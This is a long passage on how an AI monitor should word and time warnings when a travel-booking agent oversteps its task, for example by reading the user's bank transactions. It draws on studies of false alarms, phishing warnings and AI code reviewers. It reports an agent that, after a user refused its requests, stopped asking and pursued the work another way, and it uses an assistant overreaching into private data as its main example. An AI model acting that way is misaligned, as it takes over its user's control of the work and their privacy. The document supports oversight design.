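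In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each event what they had done. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to take shelter or any other protective action. In the statistical model, each ten-point rise in the ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any such action.

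Trainor and colleagues urge caution about that result, and the same survey makes it harder to explain. Almost 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false. Once the model allowed for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict how frequent people thought false alarms were. People can hardly have reasoned from their local false alarm ratio if they did not know it. They may have learned from experience without keeping count, or the counties may have differed in some way that the survey did not measure.

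A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to act. But the average county ratio was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about what happens when warnings go from mostly right to mostly wrong.

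Findings on perceived accuracy also conflict. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both kinds of error in tornado warnings to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker intention to respond. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* draws on a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, Japan. Those who thought flood warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate, but again their perceptions were not significantly related to the actual false alarm ratio. A monitor's reputation for accuracy could therefore differ a good deal from its record.

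Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 people in the United Kingdom played ten rounds of a game about extreme weather. In each round they saw a forecast and said how many of their 500 points they would offer for protection. Over the first nine rounds, about 58% of the warnings were false in one group and 25% in another. In the tenth round the forecasts were equally good for everyone, and people who saw a warning offered an average of 305 points in the first group and 330 in the second.

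That is a fall of about 8%, much smaller than the effect of the probability stated in the forecast. But false alarms in the first three rounds reduced the final offers about as much as recent ones did, so the distrust did not seem to fade. A third group, which had often met extreme weather without any warning, offered the most for protection when warned in the last round, at 349 points. The game lasted about ten minutes with at most £5 at stake, so months of false alarms could have a larger effect.

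A monitor's makers could reduce false alarms by having it warn only when a problem is more probable, but it would then miss more real problems. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game in which students decided whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000. A computer advised salting when the chance of frost reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The game included 18 freezing nights.

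| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights it advised salting | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 |

Students followed the advice more closely at the two middle settings than at either extreme. Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions, but moving from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision quality. Telling students the chance of frost along with the advice worked better. LeClerc and Joslyn found a cry-wolf effect, but little reason to accept many more misses in exchange for slightly fewer false alarms.

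People can also trust warnings too much. In three experiments with 1,313 people, Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, found that people relied on warning labels on news headlines even when the labels were wrong. They argue that people had formed this habit from earlier labels, which were mostly correct. Users may also follow a new AI monitor's warnings out of habit, so high adherence in its first weeks would not show that the warnings were accurate.

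False alarms probably reduce people's trust in later warnings (the cry-wolf effect), but the evidence does not support the idea that a few of them destroy all trust. The controlled experiments found modest effects, and the field studies had conflicting results. Designers should allow for some loss of trust from each false warning, without assuming that one mistake makes the next warning useless.

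### When a warning is worth showing

We can adapt Herley's condition to a single warning. Suppose a dangerous action causes a loss L unless the user notices the danger in time, and the warning raises the user's chance of preventing that loss by e. If the warning has a probability t of being true, its expected benefit is t × e × L.

Every warning also costs some reading time, r. If it is false, which happens with probability 1 − t, there is a chance n that the user stops anyway and loses an amount s through the needless interruption. Finally, each warning reduces attention to later ones by an amount worth a, through habituation or distrust. The monitor should warn if:

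t × e × L > r + (1 − t) × n × s + a

L should include harm to other people, and it should give rare disasters more weight than a simple average would. Defining L this way addresses two of the objections to Herley's calculation. The formula also shows why a warning system with many false alarms can be worth having. Three in four tornado warnings are false, but spending a few minutes in a shelter is a small loss compared with dying.

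Suppose the monitor has flagged the travel assistant's attempt to read the bank transactions, and 17% of such warnings are true. The other numbers in this example are invented. The warning takes ten seconds to read and makes the user 60 percentage points more likely to stop a real overreach. Users also stop for 60% of false warnings, and each needless stop takes three minutes while they check what happened and restart the booking. Lost attention to later warnings is equivalent to losing half a minute.

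Each warning takes about 2.2 minutes of the user's time, including 1.5 minutes for needless stops. The benefit is 0.17 × 0.6, or about a tenth, of the loss. The warning is therefore worth showing if the user would give up more than about 21 minutes to keep the transactions private. Many people probably would to stop the assistant from reading a year of statements, but fewer would for a single hotel refund.

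If 68% of alarms are true, the threshold drops to about 3 minutes. If 2% are true, it rises to more than 3 hours, which would make a warning about one refund hard to justify. A warning that the assistant was about to transfer the user's savings would still be easy to justify.

A warning that helps people recognise false alarms can improve the result even if the monitor is no more accurate. If users stopped for only 20% of false warnings but still stopped as often for true ones, the threshold in the 17% case would fall from 21 minutes to about 11. A warning that simply frightened people into stopping more often would raise both e and n, and needless stops would offset much of the gain.

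Designers are most likely to leave out lost attention, because much of the harm is to other people's warnings. Herley compares users' attention to a common pasture that villagers overgraze because each gains from adding an animal and all share the damage. The company behind the travel monitor loses nothing when a user tired of warnings later dismisses a fraud alert from the bank. If the company counts lost attention as zero, its threshold in the 17% case falls from 21 minutes to about 16, and it will show some warnings that do more harm than good.

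## Explanation: does saying why make people act?

A warning is more useful if it helps people recognise false alarms, and the obvious way to do that is to give the reason for the warning. A user of the travel assistant who sees only "Warning: this assistant may be unsafe" has nothing to check. An explanation is the part of a warning that gives its reason, separate from the predicted harm and the recommended action.

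Explanations come in two main styles. A feature-based explanation identifies what triggered the warning. For a suspicious email, this might be "the link does not match its label". For the travel assistant, it might be "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions, although you only asked it to find a holiday." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have made the same thing acceptable, such as "this email would be safe if the link led where its label says". For the travel assistant, the monitor could write, "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions. This would be expected if you had asked it to check a payment or work out your budget."

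The counterfactual version lets the user check the warning. Someone who did ask whether last year's hotel deposit had been refunded can see straight away that the monitor missed the request.

An explanation might make people more willing to stop for any warning, or it might help them work out which warnings are true. Researchers can easily confuse these effects when a study shows people only true warnings, because both look like better adherence.

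### Explained warnings against bare ones

*Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks* (Desolda, Aneke and colleagues, 2023) presents warnings that explain the most suspicious feature of a website. In a remote survey of 150 people, the researchers compared these with the warnings in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. Most of the explanations were understandable, but the researchers said only that they showed "some potential" to keep people away from malicious sites. *APOLLO* (Desolda, Greco and Viganò, 2024) describes the same warnings as "more understandable and effective" than the browsers' own, though a survey is better evidence that warnings are understandable than that they are effective.

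In *Enhancing Phishing Defenses*, Greco, Desolda and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 900 people, varying whether a phishing warning gave a reason and whether it appeared before or after the person opened the email. Explanations lowered click-through. In a follow-up, *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, report click-through rates of 20.8% for generic warnings and 11.8% for explained ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time (p = 0.032). They add that the reduction appeared when the warning came after the person had opened the email, so the benefit may depend on timing.

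A much larger field experiment found little or no benefit. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company that sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. A third saw no warning on these emails, a third saw a short banner telling them to be careful because the email looked suspicious, and the rest saw a banner that also listed reasons, such as a sender's name that did not match the address.

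| Warning on the fake email | Clicks | Approximate share of emails clicked | Dangerous actions, such as entering a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,964 | 10.1% | 2,994 |
| Short banner | 1,427 | 3.6% | 998 |
| Banner with reasons | 1,289 | 3.3% | 893 |

The short banner cut clicks by 64% and the banner with reasons cut them by 67%, a difference Lain and colleagues found was not significant. Giving reasons could still help slightly. The banner with reasons drew about 10% fewer clicks than the short one, and their test, which corrects for comparing three groups, can miss a difference of that size.

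The form of the warning may explain why the two experiments disagree. Greco and colleagues gave their reasons in a dialog that people had to answer. The company's banners looked just like the Outlook warnings its employees already knew, and nobody had to read them. Employees who had stopped noticing the banner would not have seen that it now contained reasons. Because the employees were doing their ordinary work and did not know about the experiment, the company's result is a better guide to what a few extra lines in a familiar banner can achieve.

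Neither comparison shows whether the reasons improved people's judgement. All the company's experimental banners appeared on fake phishing emails, so ignoring one was always a mistake.

### What people remember afterwards

An explanation might also teach people to recognise a danger when no warning appears. None of the 17 studies that Chiantera and colleagues reviewed tested this, but Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh did, over a single session, in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025). They built PhishXplain, a browser extension that runs when the browser flags a site as phishing. A small language model on the user's computer searches the page for up to four suspicious features from a list of 26. The extension then marks them on a screenshot and explains each one.

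The researchers showed 150 people warnings about four phishing sites. Half saw PhishXplain's warnings, which included explanations, and half saw Google's generic one. Everyone then judged eight new sites, four phishing and four genuine, with no warnings shown. People who had seen explanations got an average of 6.44 right, compared with a reported 5.16 for the others, although the site-by-site results imply 5.03 for that second group.

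In these results, people who had seen explanations were better at telling phishing sites from genuine ones. According to the site-by-site figures, they labelled 87% of the phishing sites and 26% of the genuine ones as phishing, a gap of 61 percentage points. The other group did so for 60% and 35%, a gap of 26 points. The explanations therefore did not simply make people suspicious of everything, although the improvement on genuine sites was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.055).

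People who scored low on a test of security knowledge benefited most from explanations. They judged 6.8 sites correctly after explained warnings and 5.0 after generic ones, while people who scored high did about equally well with either. Only 29 people scored low, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The test was fairly easy, though. The researchers chose new phishing sites with the same kinds of clues as those in the warnings, and participants judged them within minutes, knowing they were looking for phishing. Saha Roy and colleagues say that explained warnings also improved immediate compliance, but they don't report measuring it.

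The company experiment suggests that such lessons may not help people during ordinary work. When employees fell for a fake email, the company sent half of them to a web page that explained which clues they had missed, with a video and quizzes. Employees assigned to this training clicked 3,593 times over the whole experiment, and those without it clicked 3,087 times. Nobody had to read the page, and Lain and colleagues suggest that it may have given people a false sense that the company was protecting them. PhishXplain, by contrast, gave its lesson before people made a mistake, and participants had to say why each site was suspicious, which probably made them read more closely.

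### Explanations written by AI

Experts cannot write a new explanation for every suspicious email, let alone for every action an AI agent takes. Cau and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could write explanations for phishing warnings. Their 750 participants, who believed they were trying out a new email program, read 14 emails in a fictional office worker's inbox and tried the links. Clicking a link in either of the two phishing emails brought up a warning. A link in one genuine email also triggered a warning, to simulate a false alarm.

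The warnings differed only in their explanations. All of them had a prominent button leading back to the email and a less prominent link to continue. There were five groups of 150 people. One group saw feature-based explanations written by experts, and the other four saw explanations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B in one of the two styles.

The researchers asked the models for three-part explanations of at most 50 words. Feature-based explanations had to describe the suspicious feature, the danger and the possible consequences. Counterfactual explanations had to describe the feature, describe what would have made the email safe, and give an example of a safe version.

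One phishing email imitated Amazon. Claude's feature-based text said that the website was using Amazon's name as a trick, and that scammers could take over the reader's account. Llama's feature-based text said that the address had "a strange company name extension" and that the reader might be disclosing private information. Claude's counterfactual text showed what a real Amazon link would look like.

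On real phishing, people clicked through 7.48% of warnings with Claude's feature-based text and 14.62% of those with Llama's. This gap could be due to chance. A test across these two groups and the expert group gave p = 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and the direct comparison of Claude with Llama gave p = 0.084. The style of explanation made even less difference. With the two models combined, people clicked through 11.03% of warnings on real phishing when the explanations were feature-based and 12.04% when they were counterfactual (p = 0.72).

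Across true and false warnings together, click-through was 9.39% with Claude's feature-based text and 9.94% with the experts'. Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude can replace experts without making users less safe. But failing to find a difference does not prove equivalence. To prove it, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would accept, then show that the real one is smaller. Each group saw at most 300 warnings about real phishing, so with click-through near 10%, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly five percentage points either way. Claude's text could therefore be noticeably better or worse than the experts'.

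Another weakness of the comparison with experts is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to the expert text or the AI text. They took the expert group's results from the earlier experiment by Greco and colleagues, which used the same materials and procedure, but the participants may have differed.

Cau and colleagues didn't show any group a bare alert either, because Greco's team had already found it less effective. People obeyed about nine warnings in ten, but without that comparison we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The interruption and the prominent safe button might have been enough without them.

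Both models date from 2024 and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the gap between Claude and Llama is weak evidence of which current model would write the best warnings. A current model would probably write clearer and more accurate warnings, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would change what people do.

### Whether people have to understand

People rated Llama's explanations as significantly easier to understand than the experts', but Llama's protected them no better. Cau and colleagues call this the "Readability-Security Paradox". They suggest that simple, neutral wording made the danger seem smaller, whereas Claude's explanations described consequences such as a stolen account. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because Llama's higher click-through may be due to chance and the texts differed in much more than clarity.

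Other results from the study suggest that understanding does help. In the groups with counterfactual explanations, the odds of clicking through were roughly halved for each additional point in how well people said they understood the warning. However, people gave these ratings after responding to the warnings, and stopping to read could explain both the better understanding and the fewer clicks.

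Chrome's redesigned certificate warning is much stronger evidence that people can act on a warning without understanding it. The new layout made people far more cautious, even though Felt and colleagues found that the clearer wording mostly failed to make them understand the threat.

To make the text clearer, the researchers had removed technical terms, lowered the reading level from about eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh, and listed passwords, messages and credit cards as examples of what an attacker might steal. They then asked people what a hacker could see if they ignored the warning on Bank of America's website. Only 18% chose bank statements, the same share as with the old text. About two-thirds chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

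Felt and colleagues blame the conflicting advice that a warning should be short and simple but also specific and complete. They chose brevity and put the technical cause behind the "Advanced" link, so their main text described a general threat and gave no evidence about the particular website. Clearer general wording had little effect on behaviour in their experiment, but they did not test the kind of explanation an AI monitor could write about one user's request.

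Getting people to act without understanding is good enough when warnings are almost always right, as with browser warnings about malware. It works much less well for the travel monitor in the earlier example, whose warnings are true only 17% of the time. A bright "Keep the assistant out" button would probably make people stop more often for both true and false warnings. The layout can protect people who never read the text, but people need to know the reason for a warning to recognise the monitor's mistakes. Felt and colleagues also put comprehension first and treated adherence as the fallback.

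### When the reason is wrong

A fluent reason can also make a false warning more convincing. Cau and colleagues set up a false alarm in which a link labelled "protect your account" really did lead to Facebook. Claude's feature-based text nevertheless described the link as a trick attackers use to make people think they are going to Facebook, and warned that it could lead to a stolen password. Llama's text described the genuine address as an imitation.

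Most people believed the warning, or at least obeyed it. The table combines the results for the two models.

| Style of explanation | Stopped for true warnings | Stopped for the false warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 89% | 86% | 3 points |
| Counterfactual | 88% | 90% | −2 points |

People who weigh each warning should stop much more often for true ones than for false alarms, but here there was almost no difference. Cau and colleagues recommend counterfactual explanations where false alarms are common, because click-through on the false alarm was lower with them (10.00%, against 14.06% with feature-based explanations). But they also say that higher click-through is better on the false alarm, which would make counterfactual explanations worse, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.29).

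The study tested only one email in an artificial inbox, and participants lost nothing by turning back because the Facebook account was not theirs. It also had no alert without an explanation for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations made the false warning more persuasive. It does show that people can be given a reason for a warning and not notice that the reason is wrong.

*Can You Walk Me Through It?* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested SmishX, a system based on GPT-4o that classifies text messages as phishing or not and explains why. In the main study, 125 people judged ten messages, read the AI's verdicts and reasons, and judged the messages again. Their accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. The AI was right about all ten messages, so people who ignored the reasons and copied the verdicts would have scored 100%. Nobody saw the verdicts alone, so the study cannot show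 how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

In a second study, 50 people also saw a phishing message that the AI wrongly called legitimate. Twenty-four had recognised it as phishing, but 18 of them changed their minds after reading the AI's explanation. The AI gave false reassurance here, not a false warning, and again its verdict alone might have had the same effect. Still, an AI that can get most people to abandon a correct answer could probably also make them stop needlessly.

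Offering more evidence on request is unlikely to solve the problem. SmishX had a button that opened a detailed report, including a screenshot of the linked page. In the main study, 78% of participants never pressed it, although 68% wanted the report to stay available. Some people found even the short explanation too long.

In the travel monitor example, with the invented numbers used earlier, a bare alert was worth showing if the user would give up more than about 21 minutes to keep the transactions private. Suppose an explanation takes another ten seconds to read and raises the share of people who stop from 60% to 69% for true and false warnings alike. The threshold barely changes, to about 22 minutes, because the extra needless stops and reading time cancel out the benefit. If the explanation instead raises stopping to 69% for true warnings and cuts it to 40% for false ones, the threshold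 falls to about 16 minutes.

### Reasons that people can check

An explanation is more likely to improve judgement if the user can check it. Few people can tell whether a web address is genuine, but the user of the travel assistant knows what they asked for. The monitor could quote the request, "Find me a week's holiday at a sensible price", next to the action, "Read bank transactions from the past year". If the user had also asked about the hotel deposit, they would easily see that the warning had left that request out. The claim that checkable explanations work better is an inference, since none of these experiments tested explanations based on a person's own instructions.

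Greco and colleagues suggest that simpler warnings, or warnings without an explanation, may be necessary for false positives. A monitor cannot identify which of its alarms are false, but it may have an estimate of its confidence and could use more tentative wording when that is low. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for messages that look legitimate. The system would report that it had not found enough evidence to decide, rather than declare the message safe, and would suggest opening the account through the official website or app.

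Difficulty explaining a warning may itself be informative. Cau and colleagues rejected Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro for their experiment because neither would produce an explanation for the genuine email. That made sense because the researchers needed a text for every warning. In a working monitor, the same refusal would be a useful sign that the warning was false.

A missing explanation would not prove that a warning is false. In a month of testing, PhishXplain produced no explanation for about 6% of the phishing sites that Google had correctly flagged, because some attacks leave nothing suspicious on the visible page. When a monitor cannot find a reason for a warning, it could drop the warning if the possible harm is small. If the assistant might be about to empty the user's account, the monitor should still warn the user and state that it found no reason.

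## Specificity: naming the action, the harm and the remedy

Specificity is how exactly a warning states what is happening, to whom or what, with what consequence, and what to do about it. A warning can be specific without giving a reason, so a monitor that cannot explain its alarm can still report exactly what it has detected. For example, "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions. Press 'Keep out' to stop it" is specific but gives no reason for concern. "This assistant may be unsafe because its behaviour no longer matches your request" gives a reason but names no action, so the user can't tell whether the assistant is reading bank records or has opened the wrong airline's website.

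Users can judge whether the monitor is right more easily when the warning gives a reason. Naming the action, the harm and the remedy also helps them decide how much the problem matters and what to do next.

### Spelling out the consequence

Researchers who study product labels call one part of specificity "explicitness". *Effects of Explicitness in Conveying Severity Information in Product Warnings* (Laughery, Rowe-Hallbert and colleagues, 1991) defines it as how specifically a warning describes the possible injury. Severity is how bad the injury is. "May cause a mild rash for two days" describes a minor injury explicitly, while "may be fatal" describes a severe outcome without explaining how the product could kill. Explicit wording can therefore show people that a risk is small enough to take.

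Kenneth Laughery, a psychologist at Rice University, applied the idea to labels on diet supplements. In remarks reproduced in Rice History Corner's *friday follies the only thing im worried about is running out* (2020), he said that warning that a product may be hazardous "doesn't really tell consumers what they need or want to know". He also thought that good labels often fail because people assume an accident won't happen to them.

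People are also more likely to take a precaution when a label tells them exactly what to do. J. Paul Frantz, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, used a hidden camera to film 80 students, who believed he was studying background music, as they unclogged a sink and sealed a wooden plant stand. According to Pobojewski, in *Product warning labels*, more than twice as many students took a precaution when the label was explicit, for example "open a window" instead of "use in a well-ventilated area". When Frantz also moved the explicit precautions into the directions for use, compliance was six times as high as with the original label. These multiples are rough because he tested four labels on only 80 people, but they are based on observed behaviour.

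*Gaming Tasks as a Method for Studying the Impact of Warning Messages* (Haddad, Sauer and colleagues, 2020) compared explicitness with other ways of strengthening a warning. Thirty-five male students played a shopping game in which some websites carried malware. The warnings varied in their signal word ("warning", "hazard" or "stop"), in how explicitly they described the consequences, and in whether a pair of stern eyes appeared beside them. Only explicitness changed behaviour, cutting the odds of visiting a site by about a fifth. Participants found the warnings with eyes less believable.

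However, the extra caution that the explicit warnings prompted did not help the players, because obeying a warning was usually a mistake. Visiting a safe site earned 100 points, visiting an infected one lost 100, and only a fifth of the sites, chosen at random, carried malware. Someone who ignored every warning would have gained an average of 60 points per visit.

Stronger adjectives seem to achieve little. In *Restricting the Link*, Petelka, Berens and colleagues showed 485 people screenshots of email warnings that used different combinations of words such as "unsafe", "high-risk" and "dangerous". The wording made no significant difference to how likely people said they were to click. Changing the monitor's "may be unsafe" to "may be dangerous" would probably not help much.

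### What emergency alerts leave out

Research on public emergencies offers a fuller list of what a warning should contain. Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* traces the list to work by Mileti and Sorensen in 1990. Sutton's 2025 testimony to the United States Congress, *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, gives five elements: the source of the message, the hazard and its impact, the place affected, the time, and guidance on what to do. Only 8.5% of the alerts that American authorities sent to mobile phones from 2012 to 2022 contained all five. One difficulty was lack of space, as 69% of the 6,080 alerts Olson analysed were in the older 90-character format. The newer format allows 360.

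All five elements have a counterpart in the travel example. The source is the monitor, the hazard is that the assistant reads private records, and the place is the bank account. The remedy depends on the time. The user can block the assistant if it is about to read the transactions, but if it has already read them, the user needs to know how to delete what it has stored.

Several experiments support fuller messages:

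- Sutton, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, compared three kinds of message for five hazards, including blackouts and chemical releases. People who saw standardised complete messages reported better understanding, stronger belief and more confidence in their ability to act. These messages did better even than complete ones written in the usual way, so wording and order probably matter as well as content.
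- Olson, Walpole and colleagues, in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, tested alerts with and without the hazard's name on 579 residents of Sacramento. Naming the hazard and its signs improved understanding and made people think better of the sender.
- Wood, Mileti and colleagues (2017), in *Milling and Public Warnings*, found that longer warnings made people less inclined to look for confirmation before acting, which researchers call milling.

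Milling could be especially harmful with AI agents. A user who sees only "this assistant may be unsafe" has to look through browser tabs to find out what is wrong, and the assistant could finish reading the transactions in the meantime.

There may be no single element that matters most in every warning. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, removed the source, hazard, place, time or guidance from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect depended on both the missing element and the hazard. A monitor's makers would have to test their own warnings in the same way.

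These experiments mostly measured what people understood, believed and intended. Participants read the messages because researchers asked them to, so the results show how a warning can affect people who read it, but not whether people will read a longer one.

Putting the details behind a link is a poor way to save space. *Improving AMBER Alerts* (Cain, Sutton and colleagues, 2026) tested phone alerts about abducted children. Few people followed the links, and those who didn't were better informed by a complete, plain-language message than by an incomplete one with a link.

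Wording that seems exact to the writer can also be unclear to the reader. Sutton reports that many people could not tell whether "evacuation warning" or "evacuation order" meant they should leave at once. An AI monitor's warning could easily cause the same confusion with the phrase "out-of-scope read on a financial resource", which is precise to a programmer but useless to most people booking a holiday.

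### What people weigh before letting an agent act

People supervising AI agents consider some things that an emergency alert does not cover. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they decide whether to allow an agent's action, then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Participants reported their own behaviour, which the researchers did not observe.

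| What people weigh | What survey respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Scope | 81% are more willing to allow access that has clear limits |
| Fit with the task | 67% are less willing to allow an action that does not match the task |
| Environment | 82% are more willing when the agent works in a controlled or isolated setting |
| Kind of action | 98% are more willing to allow read-only access; 69% are less willing to allow deletion |
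| Kind of data | 62% would never allow access to sensitive data |

One interviewee was wary of deletion and relied on backups and Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action.

The travel assistant's action falls into both the most acceptable category and one of the least acceptable. It is read-only, which nearly everyone is comfortable with, but it involves sensitive data, which most respondents would never share. A prompt requesting "read-only access to an open tab" would sound harmless, although it describes the same action as "read your bank transactions". The action could also seem reversible because reading changes nothing in the account, but the user cannot take back the data once the assistant's maker has received it.

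The warning also has to put the important words where people look. Only 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they skim them. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter look at the command or title. These figures may overstate how carefully people read, and people may accept more in practice than they say they would, as the students in the app-store experiment did.

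The remedy needs to be as specific as the danger. After one interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, it stopped asking and continued the work another way. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the user presses "Keep out", the travel assistant might leave the bank's website alone but search the user's email for payslips. The button should make clear whether it blocks one website or any attempt to find out about the user's finances.

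### Which AI comments lead to changes

Software projects provide public records of how people respond to AI-written advice at work. In code review, someone checks a proposed change to a program before it is final. AI reviewers now write many of the review comments, some of which warn of defects.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 22,000 comments by AI tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They examined 4,486 comments from four tools, using language models to judge whether later edits dealt with each one. Two of the tools attached comments to particular lines of code, and 6.5% and 19.2% of their comments led to changes. The other two commented on whole files, with rates of 0.9% and 4.2%. The rate for human reviewers was 60%.

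Pointing to the exact place probably helps, but the tools also differed in other ways. The most successful tool's instructions were more than 400 words long and told the model to avoid generalities. About a quarter of the comments from the most popular whole-file tool contained only general advice, such as to test thoroughly.

Among the AI comments that made a specific suggestion, 4.2% of those without code led to changes, compared with 23.2% of those in which code made up more than about half of the comment. Human comments with that much code also led to changes more often than those with none (90% against 71%). Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because programmers can copy a ready-made solution with little effort.

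A larger and more recent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), also found that a suggested fix helps. It analysed 54,713 comments by three AI agents, mostly GitHub's Copilot. Programmers accepted 75.5% of comments that included a fix they could apply directly and 64.6% of those that did not. The difference was slightly larger for comments about functional defects (74.4% against 61.3%), so it was not just due to easy fixes to style or documentation.

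Length mattered much less. The median accepted comment had 356 characters and the median unaccepted one 405, a difference Cynthia and colleagues call negligible in practice. Clarity and relevance, as rated by a language model, also made little difference. All the measured features together predicted acceptance only slightly better than chance, which means much of what makes people act on a comment was not measured.

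The acceptance rates in the two studies differ widely, partly because the studies measured different things. Sun and colleagues looked for changes in the code, while Cynthia and colleagues mostly counted discussions that someone had marked as resolved. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the problem. Neither study compared how people responded to correct and incorrect comments, so a ready-made fix may also make people more likely to accept bad advice.

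### Three versions of one warning

The monitor could describe the same event in more or less detail.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Vague | "The assistant may be accessing private information." |
| Named | "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions." |
| Full | "The travel assistant is about to read a year of transactions in your current account. Its maker would receive them, and you could not take them back. 'Keep out' blocks your bank and lets the hotel search continue." |

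A vague warning is quick to read and hard to get wrong, so a monitor could use it even when it has very little information. But the same warning could refer to a saved postcode or a year of bank statements, and the user can't tell which is at stake.

The named version is just as quick to read, and the user can compare it with what they asked for. But it leaves out how much the assistant will read, where the information might go and how to stop the assistant. A user who assumes the assistant will only look at the balance may let it continue.

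The full version supplies these details in about 210 characters, well within the limit for a phone alert. It also makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user can block the bank without losing the hotel search. With the invented numbers used earlier, the threshold for showing a bare alert was about 21 minutes. If the full version takes 20 seconds to read instead of ten but cuts a needless stop from three minutes to half a minute, the threshold falls to about 11 minutes, even when users are no better at recognising false alarms.

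A sensible layout would put the named version in large type and the other details directly below. People who skim would still see the action and the data, and nobody would have to open a link to find the remedy.

### When precision misleads

Every added detail is something else the monitor can get wrong. If it gets each of four details right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all four right only 81% of the time. The full version would be wrong, for example, if the assistant ran entirely on the user's own computer and sent nothing to its maker.

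AI code reviewers often make comments that are specific but wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. In 67 of them, programmers rejected the comment as incorrect. One AI reviewer warned that a change had removed setup steps the program needed, but the steps had never existed. In another 112, the AI objected to something the programmers had done on purpose, much as the monitor might object to a bank check the user had requested.

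Exact wording may make such mistakes more convincing. Participants in the shopping game rated explicit warnings as more believable than the others (5.35 compared with 4.99 on an eight-point scale). But a specific mistake is also easier to disprove. One programmer answered an AI reviewer by pointing out that the check it had reported missing was four lines above. A vague warning such as "this code may be unsafe" would have been harder to refute. Specific details, like reasons, are therefore safest in a warning when the user can check them.

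When the monitor has incomplete information, it should be specific only about what it has detected. It might detect that the assistant has opened the bank's website but be unable to predict what the assistant will do there. "The assistant has opened your bank's website. You can keep it out or let it continue" is accurate and still offers a remedy. *An Experimental Study of Message Strategies for Mobile Alerts and Warnings* supports this approach for risks whose place, timing or severity is unclear. Messages that emphasised the reader's choices increased people's confidence that they could make a good safety decision.

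A warning about one danger may also make everything else seem safe. Suppose the assistant is about to read the user's bank transactions and is also sending a scan of their passport to an unfamiliar hotel. The monitor warns only about the bank, so the user presses "Keep out" and returns to the hotel list, thinking the problem is over. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer showed 1,105 Americans warnings about misinformation that were either general or about one topic, and found no direct overall effect on how well people told true information from false. This evidence is only distantly related, and it leaves open whether a narrow warning about an agent makes its other actions look harmless.

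The monitor could reduce this risk by stating what it has not checked, such as "This monitor cannot see the assistant's emails." That line should appear only when the assistant is using something the monitor cannot see, because users would soon ignore it if it appeared under every warning.

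## Timing and interruption: when to warn

Even an accurate, specific warning about the bank transactions helps little if the user has forgotten it by the time the assistant opens the account, or if it appears while the user is typing a passport number. The monitor in the travel example could warn at several points.

| When | What the monitor could display | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
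| Long before | "This assistant has opened bank records during earlier bookings." | Log out of the bank, or set a rule that keeps the assistant out |
| At the moment of decision | "The assistant is about to read your bank transactions." | Keep the assistant out |
| During another task | The same message, while the user is filling in an airline's passport form | Keep the assistant out, if they take the message in |
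| Afterwards | "The assistant read your bank transactions at 14:05." | Delete what it stored and block it next time |

A warning shown when a decision is needed may interrupt the user in the middle of another task. In a browser, the user's own click triggers the danger, so a warning at that click reaches someone who is already thinking about the page. But an agent acts whenever it reaches its next step, when the user may be busy with something else.

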